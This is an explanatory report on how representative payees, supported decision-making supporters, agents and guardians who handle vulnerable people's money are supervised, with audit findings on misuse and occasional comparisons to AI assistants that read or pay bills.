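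Payees generally cannot charge for their work. The exceptions are guardians whom a court allows to charge, and certain government agencies and nonprofits that regularly serve at least five beneficiaries and have SSA's approval. Such an organization's monthly fee may not exceed 10% of the benefit or a fixed dollar amount, whichever is less. The statute originally set that amount at $25, or $50 for some people with drug or alcohol conditions, and SSA raises it with the cost of living. SSA treats any agreement for a higher fee as misuse, and an organization that knowingly overcharges commits a crime.

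### Yearly reports and site reviews

Payees who are not exempt must report to the Social Security Administration (SSA) at least once a year. According to SSA's *How does your representative payee account for the use of benefits?* (2022), the agency may ask where the beneficiary lived, who decided how to spend the money, how the payee used it, and how much the payee saved. Unless SSA also asks for supporting records, it has only the payee's own report. If a payee fails to report, SSA can require the payee to collect the payments in person at a local office, or stop sending payments to that payee.

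The reporting exemptions cover spouses, parents who live with a minor child or a disabled adult child, and legal guardians who live with a minor. SSA can still demand a report from any of them if it has reason to suspect misuse.

Site reviews cover fewer payees in more detail. SSA must arrange periodic reviews of individuals who serve 15 or more beneficiaries, certified community nonprofits, other agencies that serve 50 or more, and any payee that charges a fee. It also selects some other payees based on risk factors for misuse, including some relatives who live with the beneficiary. The required reviews usually happen every three to four years, according to the Congressional Research Service. A reviewer may interview the payee and the beneficiaries, visit their homes and examine the payee's financial records.

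The reviewers work for *protection and advocacy agencies*, organizations in each state that defend the rights of people with disabilities. They can open further reviews on their own initiative, draw up plans to correct a payee's mistakes, and refer beneficiaries to other services. They have a legal right to access records, facilities and people.

Congress gave the agencies this role in the *Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries Act of 2018*. The House passed the bill 396 to 0 and the Senate agreed unanimously, according to the Social Security Administration. The Act requires SSA to give the agencies a total of at least $25 million a year, an amount that rises with benefits. Before those increases, that was a little over $3 a year for each beneficiary with a payee. *Impact of the Representative Payee Program in 2023-2024* (2025), from the agencies' national association,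 NDRN, reported that the agencies' work affected 222,862 beneficiaries that year, or about 3% of those with payees.

The same Act reduced routine monitoring of families by creating the exemptions from yearly reports for parents and spouses, who previously had to file them. It also introduced advance designation, the list of disqualifying felonies, and the ban on payees who have payees themselves. SSA must now compare its records with state child welfare data every month and reconsider who should be payee when a child enters or leaves foster care. Congress in effect gave up millions of forms from families and paid for outsiders to visit the payees it considered riskier. That makes sense if SSA rarely learns anything from a form filed by a mother who lives with her child, but it leaves the agency more dependent on complaints and risk factors to find parents who steal.

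Each January, SSA must also tell two congressional committees how many reviews it carried out, how much misuse it found, how often its own negligence was to blame, and how much of the money it recovered.

### Who repays misused benefits

A payee misuses benefits if he uses them for someone other than the beneficiary. If he buys an overpriced phone plan for the brother whose benefits he manages, he has spent the money badly but has not misused it. SSA can still replace him, because it can remove a payee for failing to follow its guidelines or carry out his duties, as well as for misuse.

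When SSA or a court finds misuse, SSA must promptly stop paying that payee. It then pays a new payee, or the beneficiary directly if that would serve her interest. Unless the old payee is a government agency, SSA treats any misused amount he does not repay as an overpayment to him, which it can collect using its ordinary powers. The beneficiary does not have to hire a lawyer and sue, as a principal with a dishonest agent often must.

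Nonprofit payees that charge fees need a bond or insurance against theft by their officers and employees, but relatives who serve as payees need no bond. The eCFR sets the minimum at one average month of benefits plus the beneficiaries' savings and interest. An organization that receives $12,000 a month and holds $5,000 in savings therefore needs $17,000 of cover. That would cover the theft of one month's benefits and all the savings, but it might not cover the losses if a bookkeeper took a little every month for years.

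The beneficiary's strongest protection is repayment by SSA itself, with public money. Whether she gets it depends on who her payee was, under rules in the Social Security Administration's *Who is liable if your representative payee misuses your benefits?* (2004) and the statute:

| Who misused the benefits | When SSA repays the beneficiary |
|---|---|
| An organization of any size | In every case |
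| An individual who served 15 or more beneficiaries in any month of the period of misuse | In every case |
| An individual who served 14 or fewer throughout | Only if SSA's negligent failure to investigate or monitor him resulted in the misuse |

Suppose a payee takes $2,400 from a beneficiary between March and August, and SSA recovers $900 from him and passes it on to her. If he was payee for 15 people in May, SSA must pay her the other $1,500, even if he served only ten in each of the other months. If he never served more than 14, and SSA did its job properly, she gets only the $900 and whatever else SSA collects from him. She can't receive more than the $2,400 he took in either case.

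The statute does not explain why this should depend on the number of clients, but there are good reasons for it. A payee with many clients can harm all of them at once and may owe far more than he could repay. He is also running something closer to a business, which SSA approved and has to inspect, so SSA is much better placed than any one client to notice a problem. It can also spread the cost of a theft across the program. The same reasoning would apply to a provider whose software pays bills for thousands of users.

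A guarantee to replace benefits misused by family payees would be harder to run. If a son and his mother share a kitchen, it may be impossible to tell whose groceries her benefits bought. The guarantee would also tempt some families to spend the money together and then report it stolen. SSA would have to look closely at millions of households to prevent this.

The 15-person threshold for guaranteed repayment is still crude, because a beneficiary whose payee served 14 people is no better able to protect herself than one whose payee served 15. It also doesn't match the threshold for inspection. SSA guarantees the money of clients at an agency that serves 20 people, but if the agency charges no fee and is not a certified nonprofit, it faces no automatic site review. Relatives serve most beneficiaries who have payees, and presumably few relatives serve 15 people, so most people with payees have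 no automatic guarantee.

They have to rely on the negligence rule. SSA is negligent if it fails to investigate or monitor a payee, or if it departs from its own procedures when it does. SSA's examples include responding too slowly to a report of misuse and failing to stop payments after finding misuse. The failure must also have caused the loss. For example, a husband might spend his wife's benefits on himself for two years. He does not have to file yearly reports, so SSA breaks no rule by not asking for them. His wife would probably have to show that SSA skipped a step when it appointed him, or that someone warned it and it did not act in time.

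## Supported decision-making laws and their critics

A representative payee decides how to spend someone else's benefits, and the beneficiary can usually object only afterwards. Supported decision-making instead assumes that the beneficiary might manage her own money if somebody explained the bills. Most American states that recognize these arrangements do little to supervise the helper, because the helper never takes over the decision. Kohn (2021), a law professor, argued in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* that this lack of supervision exposes people to exploitation. Kohn favors the practice itself but objects to how states have written it into law.

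### Article 12

The main legal source of supported decision-making is Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Nations adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and governments must give them access to the support they may need to use it. Governments must also keep these arrangements free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and have an independent body review them regularly. Most UN members have ratified the Convention, but the United States has not.

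In *Supported Decision-Making* (2021), Costanzo, Krieger and Glen, lawyers who ran pilot projects in Massachusetts and New York, explain the theory by distinguishing mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's ability to think a decision through, and legal capacity is the right to have that decision count. A court that orders guardianship removes some of a person's legal capacity because it finds her mental capacity lacking. If a supporter can make up for what she lacks, the court has no reason to intervene. Kohn compares this to letting a driver wear glasses for the eye test.

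Lawyers disagree about how far Article 12 goes. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention read it as requiring countries to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making. Costanzo and colleagues accept this reading, but Kohn considers it indefensible. This reading is hard to apply to someone with advanced dementia who can no longer express a preference. Kohn notes that researchers have not settled how far support can help people with severe dementia or profound intellectual disabilities.

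But the assessments that lead to guardianship are unreliable. According to *Model Language for Supported Decision-Making Statutes*, a 2020 law review note, two doctors using the same test can disagree about whether a patient has capacity, and in one study some healthy participants failed.

American states have adopted the idea mainly by giving legal force to written agreements between a person and a supporter. Kohn counted ten states and the District of Columbia with such laws in March 2021. By April 2026, at least 24 states and the District had them, according to *State Supported Decision Making Laws and Court Decisions*, an advocacy group's survey. At least 18 states, many of them among those 24, require courts or people seeking a guardianship to consider supported decision-making first.

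### The Texas agreement form

Texas passed the first of these laws, the *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act*, in 2015. It covers adults with disabilities who need help with everyday decisions but are not legally incapacitated. A supporter may help the adult understand the options and their consequences, obtain and make sense of relevant records, and communicate the decision to others. The supporter may not make the decision, and nothing in the Act lets a supporter sign a contract or a check for the adult.

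The Act contains a form that agreements must broadly follow. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability wants his sister's help with money. The form first lists her duties to act in good faith, stay within the agreement, act "loyally and without self-interest", and avoid conflicts of interest. He then marks yes or no for three areas: food, clothing and shelter; his physical health; and his financial affairs. He chooses yes only for his financial affairs. A printed sentence below these choices bars her from making decisions for him.

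Two more yes-or-no lines deal with releases, separate documents that would let his sister see his health or education records. Both siblings then sign before a notary or two witnesses, who can be as young as 14. The form ends with a warning to report any suspected abuse by the supporter to a state hotline.

The form thus separates access to information from both the authority to decide and the role of supporter. Marking yes for financial affairs does not give the man's sister access to any bank records. The form has no line for a bank release, so he would have to arrange access with the bank. His sister may help him get only information relevant to a decision the agreement covers, and she must keep it confidential. He can still ask for the same information without her.

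The terms of this agreement resemble ChatGPT's read-only bank link. But if the man gives his sister his banking password so that she can read the statements, only the agreement stops her from moving the money.

An AI assistant that reads a phone bill, explains the charges and waits for the user to approve the payment does roughly what a supporter does. An assistant that pays by itself within a $300 limit is closer to an agent under a power of attorney. The comparison with a supporter assumes that the user really decides when she taps "approve", and researchers have begun to test that assumption.

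Software cannot be a supporter in Texas because the Act defines a supporter as an adult. It can still count as support under other laws. Under the uniform guardianship act, which several states have adopted, a court may appoint a guardian only for someone who cannot manage "even with appropriate supportive services, technological assistance, or supported decision making". A woman who can handle her bills with an app would therefore have a good argument against a guardianship over her money.

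### Who watches a supporter

Any adult can become a supporter in Texas. The state runs no background checks and does not require supporters to complete training, keep accounts or file reports. A man convicted of identity theft normally could not serve as a representative payee, but he could become a supporter if the person he helps agreed.

The person's main protection is the ability to end the arrangement. The sample agreement in Fort Bend County Libraries' *Supported Decision-Making Agreement* (2020) lets either side revoke it at any time. The Texas Act also ends an agreement automatically if the state's protective services department finds that the supporter abused, neglected or exploited the person, if a court finds the supporter criminally liable for doing so, or if a guardian takes office.

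Some other states make it harder to end an agreement. Alaska requires two witnesses or a notary, and requires the person to notify the supporter in person, by certified mail or electronically. In Indiana and Louisiana, the person must revoke the agreement in writing and give the supporter a copy. Kohn points out that someone who needs help with paperwork may not manage these steps. Formalities produce a document to show a bank, but they burden the person who wants to leave more than the supporter who may be exploiting her.

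Texas relies on outsiders to notice abuse. Anyone who knows of an agreement and has cause to believe that the supporter is exploiting the person must report it. The Act also protects anyone who relies in good faith on an agreement from civil and criminal liability. A bank clerk may see a suspicious withdrawal, but if a man's supporter is his sister, nobody outside the family is likely to see her talk him into it.

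A bill before the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) would have created a program to help people who believed a supporter was going beyond the agreement. The legislature instead set up a working group on topics including supporters' conflicts of interest and their help with financial transactions.

### British Columbia and Ireland

The American laws draw heavily on a Canadian one, British Columbia's Representation Agreement Act, adopted in 1996, which Kohn describes as a ready model for the states. An adult there can sign an agreement even if she lacks the capacity to make an ordinary contract. Whether she can do so depends partly on whether she expresses preferences and trusts the person she has chosen. The agreement can let her representative help her make decisions or make them for her, which is closer to a power of attorney.

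A basic agreement can cover routine money matters such as paying bills and depositing a pension, but it must then generally name a monitor, unless the representative is the spouse of the person making the agreement or she appoints two representatives who must act together. A monitor who suspects a problem can demand the representative's accounts, and must tell a public official if the problem continues. This is a sensible safeguard for someone who may not be able to check the accounts herself, though it requires her to find a second trustworthy person.

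Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came fully into operation in 2023, separates these roles into three levels of help, the first of which is provided by a human "assistant". The right level depends on how much the person can do with support.

| Helper in Ireland | Source of authority | Who decides | Routine supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistant | A written agreement | The person | None, but a public official can investigate complaints |
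| Co-decision-maker | An agreement on a public register | The person and the helper jointly | Yearly reports |
| Decision-making representative | A court order | The helper, within the order | Yearly reports |

A co-decision-maker must sign any document that a joint decision requires, but must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable.

In Ireland, the Director of the Decision Support Service keeps the register, reviews the yearly reports and investigates complaints. A bank with a legitimate interest can check whether a co-decision-making agreement is still in force. In Texas, by contrast, a supporter can keep showing people a copy of an agreement that the person they support has ended. But Ireland supervises decision-making assistants least, and they are the helpers most like American supporters. The Irish drafters evidently thought helpers with no authority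 to make decisions need less supervision.

### Kohn's criticism

Nobody needs a statute to ask a relative for advice, so Kohn examined what supported decision-making statutes add. She found that in most states the only new right they gave the person receiving support was to have the supporter keep information confidential. The statutes also gave supporters legal status and gave banks and doctors immunity from claims that the person might otherwise have brought.

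Suppose the sister tells the bank that her brother wants $5,000 moved into her account, but he has never heard of the plan. Under the Texas Act, anyone who receives an agreement "shall rely" on it, with no exception for suspicion. The bank could argue that the agreement only lets her communicate his decisions, and that he never made this one. But a clerk cannot easily tell a real decision from an invented one. If the bank pays in good faith, the Act protects it, and the brother has to recover the money from his sister.

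Texas requires a bank that suspects the sister of wrongdoing to report her but, unlike the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, does not expressly allow the bank to refuse her. The Texas statute's wording supports Kohn on this point.

Some of Kohn's other objections apply more to other states' laws than to Texas's. Alaska, Delaware and Nevada let a supporter enforce a decision without the person's involvement. Kohn imagines a man who quarrels with a friend and tells his supporter that he never wants to see the friend again. The supporter, who has always disliked the friend, blocks the friend's number and turns him away, so the two never get the chance to make up. Texas has no such provision, and it makes supporters fiduciaries, which Kohn considers the most meaningful right in any of these statutes. North Dakota shields supporters who act in good faith from claims of ordinary negligence.

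Kohn also objects that reporting duties invade the person's privacy, because they can cover a doctor or priest who learns of the agreement. The objection matters less in Texas, where the law already required anyone who suspected exploitation of a disabled adult to report it.

### Undue influence and ordinary steering

*Undue influence* is pressure or manipulation that overcomes a person's free will, so that what looks like her decision is really someone else's. A court can set aside a contract or will that results from it. California's elder abuse law defines it as excessive persuasion that overcomes free will and produces an unfair result. Courts there consider how vulnerable the person was, how much authority the other party seemed to have and what tactics they used, and how fair the outcome was.

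If the sister threatened to stop visiting unless her brother gave her $5,000, a court might well find undue influence. But she can also affect his decisions without threatening him or even meaning to. Suppose the phone company offers four plans. She explains three, starting with the one she uses, and leaves out a cheap prepaid plan because she thinks he would forget to top it up. He picks the first. She has told him nothing false and gained nothing, and he would sincerely say the choice was his.

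In Kohn's general account of this problem, a supporter's own values affect which facts seem relevant, which options seem realistic, and how the supporter reports the decision to others. Undue influence law developed for disputes over suspicious gifts and wills, and it would rarely apply to the phone plan. The Texas requirement that nobody use undue influence to obtain an agreement does not apply either, because it covers only the signing of the agreement, not later decisions. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest would help if the sister earned a commission on the first plan.

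An AI assistant that shortlists phone plans makes the same kind of selection, and its provider may well have a commercial interest in the result. The user might have the capacity to compare all four plans herself, but she asked the assistant to do it so that she would not have to.

### The reply from pilot organizers

Costanzo and colleagues argue that the freedom to ask for advice is of little use if nobody accepts the decision. A woman may discuss an operation with her supporters and choose to have it, but her doctor may refuse because he doubts that she can consent. He may insist on a guardian, which she was trying to avoid. Costanzo and colleagues therefore see agreement statutes as a kind of civil rights law, and consider immunity a reasonable concession to get doctors and banks to cooperate.

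The Texas Act provides only part of this. It requires the doctor to rely on the agreement but sets no penalty if he refuses, and it has no equivalent of the court orders that can make a bank accept a power of attorney. The woman therefore has no clear way to enforce the doctor's duty.

Costanzo and colleagues agree with Kohn that a signed form alone invites abuse. Such a form is easy to produce in Texas, where Disability Rights Texas' *Supported Decision-Making Agreement* (2016) now offers an online tool for making one. In the New York pilot, a trained facilitator first worked with the person, then taught her chosen supporters to stop deciding for her, and finally helped them all negotiate the agreement. This usually took 9 to 14 one-hour meetings. The organizers also developed training for local mediators who could handle later disputes. They estimated that a statewide service would cost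 about $7,000 per person, which they expected the state to recover through savings elsewhere.

New York's legislature included this process in a law it passed in 2022, to take effect 90 days after the necessary regulations. Under the New York State Senate's *Facilitation of agreement* (2022), the duties of banks, doctors and other outsiders apply only if the person and her supporters have worked with a facilitator or educator. That professional must sign the agreement. According to FindLaw's *Form of agreement*, it must also have the person's statement attached, saying that she made the particular decision with the agreed support.

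An outsider must then honor the decision. According to FindLaw's *Legal effect of decisions made with support and third-party obligations*, however, the outsider may refuse if there is substantial cause to believe that the person has revoked the agreement, that the supporter is abusing, coercing, unduly influencing or financially exploiting her, or that the decision will cause her substantial and imminent harm.

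These rules address much of Kohn's criticism. The sister could not move the $5,000 on her word alone, because the bank would have no duty to act without her brother's own statement. A suspicious bank could also refuse. But the exception for harmful decisions lets a bank second-guess a supported person in a way that other customers might not tolerate.

The New York law does less to prevent steering. According to Public.Law's *Duties, responsibilities, and authority of supporters*, supporters must respect decisions they disagree with. Facilitation may teach the sister to mention the prepaid plan, but if she still leaves it out, her brother can truthfully attest that he chose with her support. An approval screen in a payment app has the same weakness, because it records the user's approval but not the options the assistant left out.

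Kohn would prefer agreements without legal force. States could publish model forms, pay for training, make it easier for people to share their records with a supporter, and bar guardianship wherever support is enough. This would avoid giving new powers to a dishonest supporter. But the woman who wants the operation would still depend on her doctor to accept her consent, unless she could persuade a court that he was discriminating against her.

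## Audits and case records of abuse by human representatives

Kohn's warning about exploitation is hard to test because states such as Texas keep no register of supporters for researchers to sample. Payees are easier to study because SSA knows who they are. Auditors, survey researchers and inspectors have examined them repeatedly since the early 2000s. There is much less evidence on powers of attorney.

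Published figures often don't distinguish between how much abuse happens, how much is detected, and how much money is recovered. An agency can count the cases it has recorded and the dollars it has collected, but it can only estimate the abuse it has missed, which may be most of the total.

### How weak detection produces a low rate

In a hypothetical program with 100,000 payees, 1,000 of them each steal $2,000 in a year. Beneficiaries or relatives complain about 50 of the thieves. Staff replace most of those 50 without writing down why, and record misuse in only 10 cases. They recover 30% of the money in the recorded cases.

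| | Payees | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse that happens | 1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Abuse that somebody reports | 50 | $100,000 |
| Abuse that the agency records | 10 | $20,000 |
| Money that comes back | | $6,000 |

The true rate of misuse is 1%, but people report only 5% of it and staff record only 20% of what people report, so the official rate is 0.01%. The agency can truthfully announce that misuse is very rare and that it recovers 30% of the losses it records, even though victims have got back only 0.3% of what they lost.

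A better-run program can look much worse. If it had 500 thieves among its 100,000 payees, and its auditors caught and recorded half of them, its official rate would be 0.25%. That is 25 times the first program's rate, even though there was half as much theft.

### The 2007 study of payees

In 2000 a television newsmagazine reported on a payee who had misused $213,000 belonging to 146 beneficiaries, or about $1,460 each. The story led to congressional hearings and then a 2004 law, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *The Representative Payee Program* (2010). The law required regular site reviews of certain payees and a study of how payees were using beneficiaries' money.

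A committee published that study as the National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007). A survey company interviewed more than 5,000 payees and the beneficiaries of about half of them. Congress had limited the survey to individuals who served fewer than 15 people and organizations that served fewer than 50 and charged no fee. This left about 3.5 million payees, most of them individuals whom inspectors would not routinely visit.

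Most of the answers were reassuring. Almost 95% of beneficiaries said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their payee, and about 86% of payees said they were in touch with the beneficiary at least once a week. But satisfaction is weak evidence that payees aren't stealing, since a beneficiary who never sees a bank statement may be satisfied with a payee who skims money from the account.

In nine cases the payee did not know where the beneficiary was, and the interviewers could not find the person either, although SSA was still sending the benefits. The National Research Council estimated that payees in this position received nearly $54 million a year. It could not tell whether they were saving or spending the money.

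SSA was officially reporting a misuse rate of less than 0.01% at the time. To detect misuse, it relied on yearly accounting forms, complaints, and occasional audits by its independent Office of the Inspector General. The committee concluded that neither the forms nor the audits detected misuse, and that complaints were too unreliable to be the main method.

The form had the year's total benefits printed on it, and the payee filled in how much had gone to each of a few categories. A dishonest payee only had to make the categories add up to that total, and some honest or careless payees gave figures that did not. SSA approved a form on which a payee who had received $26,102 claimed to have spent $58,596 on food and housing. Another payee reported saving $13,000 from a lump sum of $83,067, and SSA then approved the next year's form, which listed the previous year's savings as zero. Staff told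 the committee that the forms had exposed very little misuse in more than 30 years.

One woman, who was payee for a man who had received a lump sum of $70,687, openly described on the back of her form how the money was spent. She wrote that he had given at least $40,000 to his daughter, apparently herself, to pay off debts and buy a house, $10,000 to his brother, $5,000 to a granddaughter for her wedding, and $2,000 to a grandson for a car. These gifts total at least $57,000, about four-fifths of the lump sum.

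The committee called this a clear case of misuse, yet SSA's database did not list her or any other payee in that part of the study as a misuser. She said the man made the gifts himself, but a payee is supposed to decide how the money is spent and put the beneficiary's own needs first. Someone would have had to talk to him to learn whether he understood and wanted the gifts, and SSA's review of the form did not require that.

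SSA still uses the form for payees who are not exempt. According to SSA, staff must interview a payee face to face if they cannot resolve unacceptable answers or if the payee ignores two requests for a report. A payee who is stealing can therefore avoid a mandatory interview under these rules by returning the form on time with plausible numbers.

Complaints alerted SSA to some misuse, but much of it was missing from the official count. Staff told the committee that a typical misuse case took at least 10 hours to document and that nobody encouraged them to do it. Instead, they tended to treat the money as an overpayment, or to replace the payee and note that they had found a more suitable one. Many believed the Inspector General would not pursue a case below a certain sum, most often $20,000. Some payees reportedly tried different local offices, where staff might not know why the payees had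 lost an earlier appointment.

The Inspector General's audits used small random samples, and apparently none had ever found misuse. In 2005 the auditors looked at 275 individual payees who served 359 beneficiaries. They confirmed that all the beneficiaries existed, found that 356 had their needs met, and reached no conclusion about the other three.

Finding no misusers in a sample of 275 payees rules out, with 95% confidence, only misuse rates above about 1.1%. Among 3.5 million payees, a rate of 1.1% would mean about 38,000 misusers. If the rate were 0.2%, even auditors who missed nothing would have about a 58% chance (0.998^275) of finding no misusers in a sample that size.

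To look where misuse seemed most likely, the committee scored payees on traits it expected misusers to have, picked 76 cases, and sent a team of one auditor and one social scientist to each. The teams found 16 misusers and another 17 cases in which misuse was possible but there was too little information to confirm it. From these results, the National Research Council estimated that more than 40,000 payees fitted the profile, and that investigating them would probably uncover about 7,000 misusers and another 7,000 uncertain cases.

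Seven thousand is 0.2% of the payees in the study, at least 20 times SSA's figure. The comparison is rough because SSA had reported an amount of misuse, while the committee counted payees, and 76 cases are a small basis for a national estimate. Still, the 0.2% is probably too low, because it leaves out the uncertain cases and any misuse among the roughly 3.4 million payees who did not fit the profile.

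Using warning signs to target audits burdens honest payees. The SSA paper *Selected Characteristics and Self-Perceived Performance* (2009) lists the committee's 15 signs, which include living apart from the beneficiary, being under 50, receiving welfare and having been in prison. Almost every individual payee showed at least one sign and the average was just over three, so a single sign doesn't help an agency choose whom to audit. Some of the signs are also associated with poverty, so an agency that relies on them will question many poor families who have done nothing wrong. Even in the committee's carefully chosen group, 43 of the 76 payees had neither misused funds nor been suspected of it.

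### What site reviews found

SSA now selects some payees for review with a statistical model, much as the committee recommended. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the states' protection and advocacy agencies carried out 6,870 reviews and educational visits, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Representative Payee Reviews and Educational Visits* (2024). The model selected 3,647 of these, and another 673 followed an event that raised doubts about the payee.

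Reviewers found at least one deficiency in 4,241 (about 80%) of the 5,276 payee reviews that SSA had closed or was closing. This is not a misuse rate, because a deficiency can be a bank account with the wrong title, a late report or an out-of-date address, as well as a payee moving a beneficiary's money into its own operating account.

Problems found in reviews often had no documented follow-up. In 16 of a random sample of 30 reviews with deficiencies, the auditors found that reviewers or SSA staff had not taken the required action or had not recorded it. SSA's own action or record was missing in 15 of those 16. In one of these cases, a payee had transferred a beneficiary's funds to its operating account, and the auditors found no evidence that SSA had followed up. With only 30 cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%, but even a third would be a serious weakness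 in SSA's most thorough kind of monitoring.

Reviewers were also late in visiting payees that had just begun to charge fees. They are supposed to visit each one within six months to check that it understands its duties and can keep records, but they missed that deadline for 74 out of 100. SSA blamed a slow start to the program, the pandemic and a programming error that miscalculated the due dates.

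In the 2023–2024 program year, reviewers interviewed 3,745 payees and held 18,680 interviews with beneficiaries, guardians and others, according to NDRN's *Representative Payee Review Program 2023-2024 Overview* (2025). They interviewed about one in 1,500 of the program's roughly 5.7 million payees. NDRN counts 222,862 beneficiaries as affected, but that figure includes everyone the interviewed payees served, most of whom the reviewers cannot have met.

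Congress guarantees $25 million a year for this work, or more than $6,600 for each payee interviewed. At that rate, visiting every payee once a year would cost about $38 billion, nearly half of the benefits that payees manage. Families would surely cost less to review than large organizations, but SSA could still visit only a small fraction of them.

| Monitoring method | What it found |
|---|---|
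| Yearly accounting forms | Very little misuse in more than 30 years |
| Complaints | Some misuse, which staff often recorded as something else |
| Random audit of 275 payees | No misuse |
| Targeted audits of 76 payees | 16 misusers and 17 possible ones |
| Site reviews | At least one deficiency in about 80% of finished reviews, many of them about records or accounts |

The forms revealed few problems. Most were found when someone questioned a payee and looked at the accounts. Of the methods in the table, only the targeted audits gave a reliable count of payees who stole. Complaints also exposed problems when a relative was close enough to notice and staff were willing to investigate.

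The reviews continued into 2025, but SSA became slower to act on them. In October, Gillibrand and Wyden (2025), the senior Democrats on the Senate's aging and finance committees, wrote to the protection and advocacy agencies about reports of significant delays. SSA has to approve any corrective action a reviewer proposes, and approvals had reportedly slowed at most of its regional offices after staff cuts and reorganization. One agency had several urgent cases of abuse or neglect awaiting action, including one still waiting after five months.

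Some states were still reviewing payees. Disability Rights Florida's *2025 Case and Financial Data* lists 1,043 new cases, of which 26%, or about 270, were payee reviews. NDRN's *Representative Payees* reported in June 2025 that Maine's agency had rescued a person who had a payee from neglect and financial exploitation in a remote part of the state.

### The men at the turkey plant

Gillibrand and Wyden mention a payee that effectively used beneficiaries as forced labor at a turkey processing plant. The payee was Henry's Turkey Service, a Texas company. In the 1970s it began sending men with intellectual disabilities to Atalissa, Iowa, where they lived in an old schoolhouse and worked at a nearby plant. The company was their employer, landlord and payee. It collected their benefits and deducted most of their wages for room, board and care, which left each man about $65 a month. Some of the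 men lived this way for more than 30 years.

It ended in February 2009. The sister of one of the men had discovered that he had almost no savings after decades of work, and she alerted the state and a newspaper. Iowa officials then moved the last 21 men out of the building.

An accounting form was unlikely to expose the company, because room and board are a proper use of benefits. The abuse was that the men received so little for the money and that the company could set the price of everything it sold them. A visitor who inspected the schoolhouse and asked the men about their pay would have had a much better chance of discovering this. Even today, an organization with only 21 beneficiaries might not get an automatic site review.

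A federal judge ordered the company to pay about $1.3 million in back wages in 2012. The next year a jury awarded 32 of the men $240 million for discrimination and abuse, but a legal cap on damages reduced the award to $1.6 million, or $50,000 each.

### Getting the money back

Even a criminal conviction does not ensure repayment. Courts can order people convicted of Social Security fraud to repay SSA. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Court-ordered Restitutions for Individuals Convicted of Social Security Fraud* (2026) examined 66 of the 1,506 orders issued in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. These orders cover all kinds of Social Security fraud, so they give no separate recovery rate for payees.

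SSA had properly recorded and monitored 43 of the 66 orders and had collected about $2.1 million on them. It had not properly recorded, or may not have monitored, the other 23, and about $1.1 million on those orders was still outstanding. The auditors estimated that similar failures affected $18.6 million across all the orders.

In one case, a court ordered a person in May 2017 to repay about $36,000, but SSA did not enter the debt in its systems. The auditors pointed this out in 2019, and SSA still had not entered the debt more than eight years after the order. Meanwhile, the person had paid $1,075, and SSA staff sent back $425 of that because the systems showed no debt.

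After the 2019 audit, SSA had built a tool to track these orders, but it did not connect to SSA's other systems, and the agency had not designed it to monitor whether the money came in.

Uncollected restitution matters most to beneficiaries whose relatives stole from them, because SSA does not automatically replace what they lost.

The Inspector General's overall totals are also a poor measure of payee abuse. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 157,866 allegations and 228 convictions and pretrial diversions for the six months to March 2026. But 33,180 of the allegations were about scammers, such as people posing as officials, and the rest range from faked disabilities to threats against staff. Most of the convictions came from allegations made in earlier periods, so dividing convictions by allegations would not give a conviction rate.

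### Losses caused by the supervisor

Beneficiaries can lose money even when no payee is dishonest. When a payee dies or SSA removes one, SSA may withhold the benefits of a child under 15 or a legally incompetent adult until it finds a replacement. It then owes the beneficiary the money it withheld.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Benefits Withheld Pending the Selection of a Representative Payee* (2025) reviewed the cases of 100 people whose benefits had been withheld for this reason. SSA had mishandled 46 of them. In 43 of those cases, it resumed or ended the person's benefits without properly dealing with the withheld money, which it then held for another 51 months on average. The report estimated that SSA owed $10.9 million to about 5,100 people, an average of a little over $2,100 each.

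One beneficiary's payee died in early 2021. SSA chose a new payee that April and restarted the payments, but by July 2025 it still had not paid the $2,094 it had withheld in February and March 2021. The new payee could have complained, but might not have known about the money.

The main cause was a gap in SSA's software. The system alerts staff twice a year to withheld money that nobody has dealt with, but it was not designed to do so when the old payee had died, as in 39 of the 43 unpaid cases. It did produce an alert for each of the other four, but staff marked two of those as resolved without paying. SSA agreed to fix the alerts. In January 2026 it was still working out what to change, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Office of the Inspector General Audit Recommendations that Had Not Been Implemented* (2026).

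### Why nobody knows the rate for powers of attorney

Researchers can't calculate how often agents abuse a power of attorney in most American states, because those states don't know how many agents there are or how many of them steal. A principal can sign the document in front of a notary and keep it in a drawer until she needs it, so there is no list to sample from, even for a small random sample like the Inspector General's. Court files contain only the disputes that somebody noticed and could afford to bring, and police may record a theft without recording that the thief held a power of attorney.

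Surveys of older people avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on complaints. *Under the Radar* (2011), by the charity Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and New York City's Department for the Aging, compared interviews of more than 4,000 older New Yorkers with the cases known to agencies in the state. It estimated that for every case of financial exploitation that reached an agency, about 44 others did not.

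This covers several kinds of exploitation, not only abuse by agents under a power of attorney, so it doesn't give the rate for those agents. It suggests that official counts of family theft may be dozens of times too low. The interviews also left out people too impaired to answer questions on the telephone, who are among the easiest to steal from.

England and Wales are in a better position because the Public Guardian registers lasting powers of attorney. The register holds several million powers, and in recent years the office has opened a few thousand investigations a year, some of them into court-appointed deputies. That is fewer than one investigation a year for every thousand registered powers. But the office generally investigates after somebody raises a concern, so this figure has the same weakness as SSA's old figure. Some of the people it investigates are innocent, and nobody may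 ever raise a concern about an agent whose principal has no visitors.

### Guardians under court supervision

Court supervision does not reliably prevent abuse by guardians. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010. It then examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people.

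Courts had failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of these cases. In six, they had not screened the guardian adequately and had put people with criminal convictions or serious money problems in charge of large estates. The cases show that requiring guardians to report to a judge gives little protection if nobody reads the reports. They can't be used to estimate how often guardians steal, because the GAO chose cases in which abuse had already come to light.

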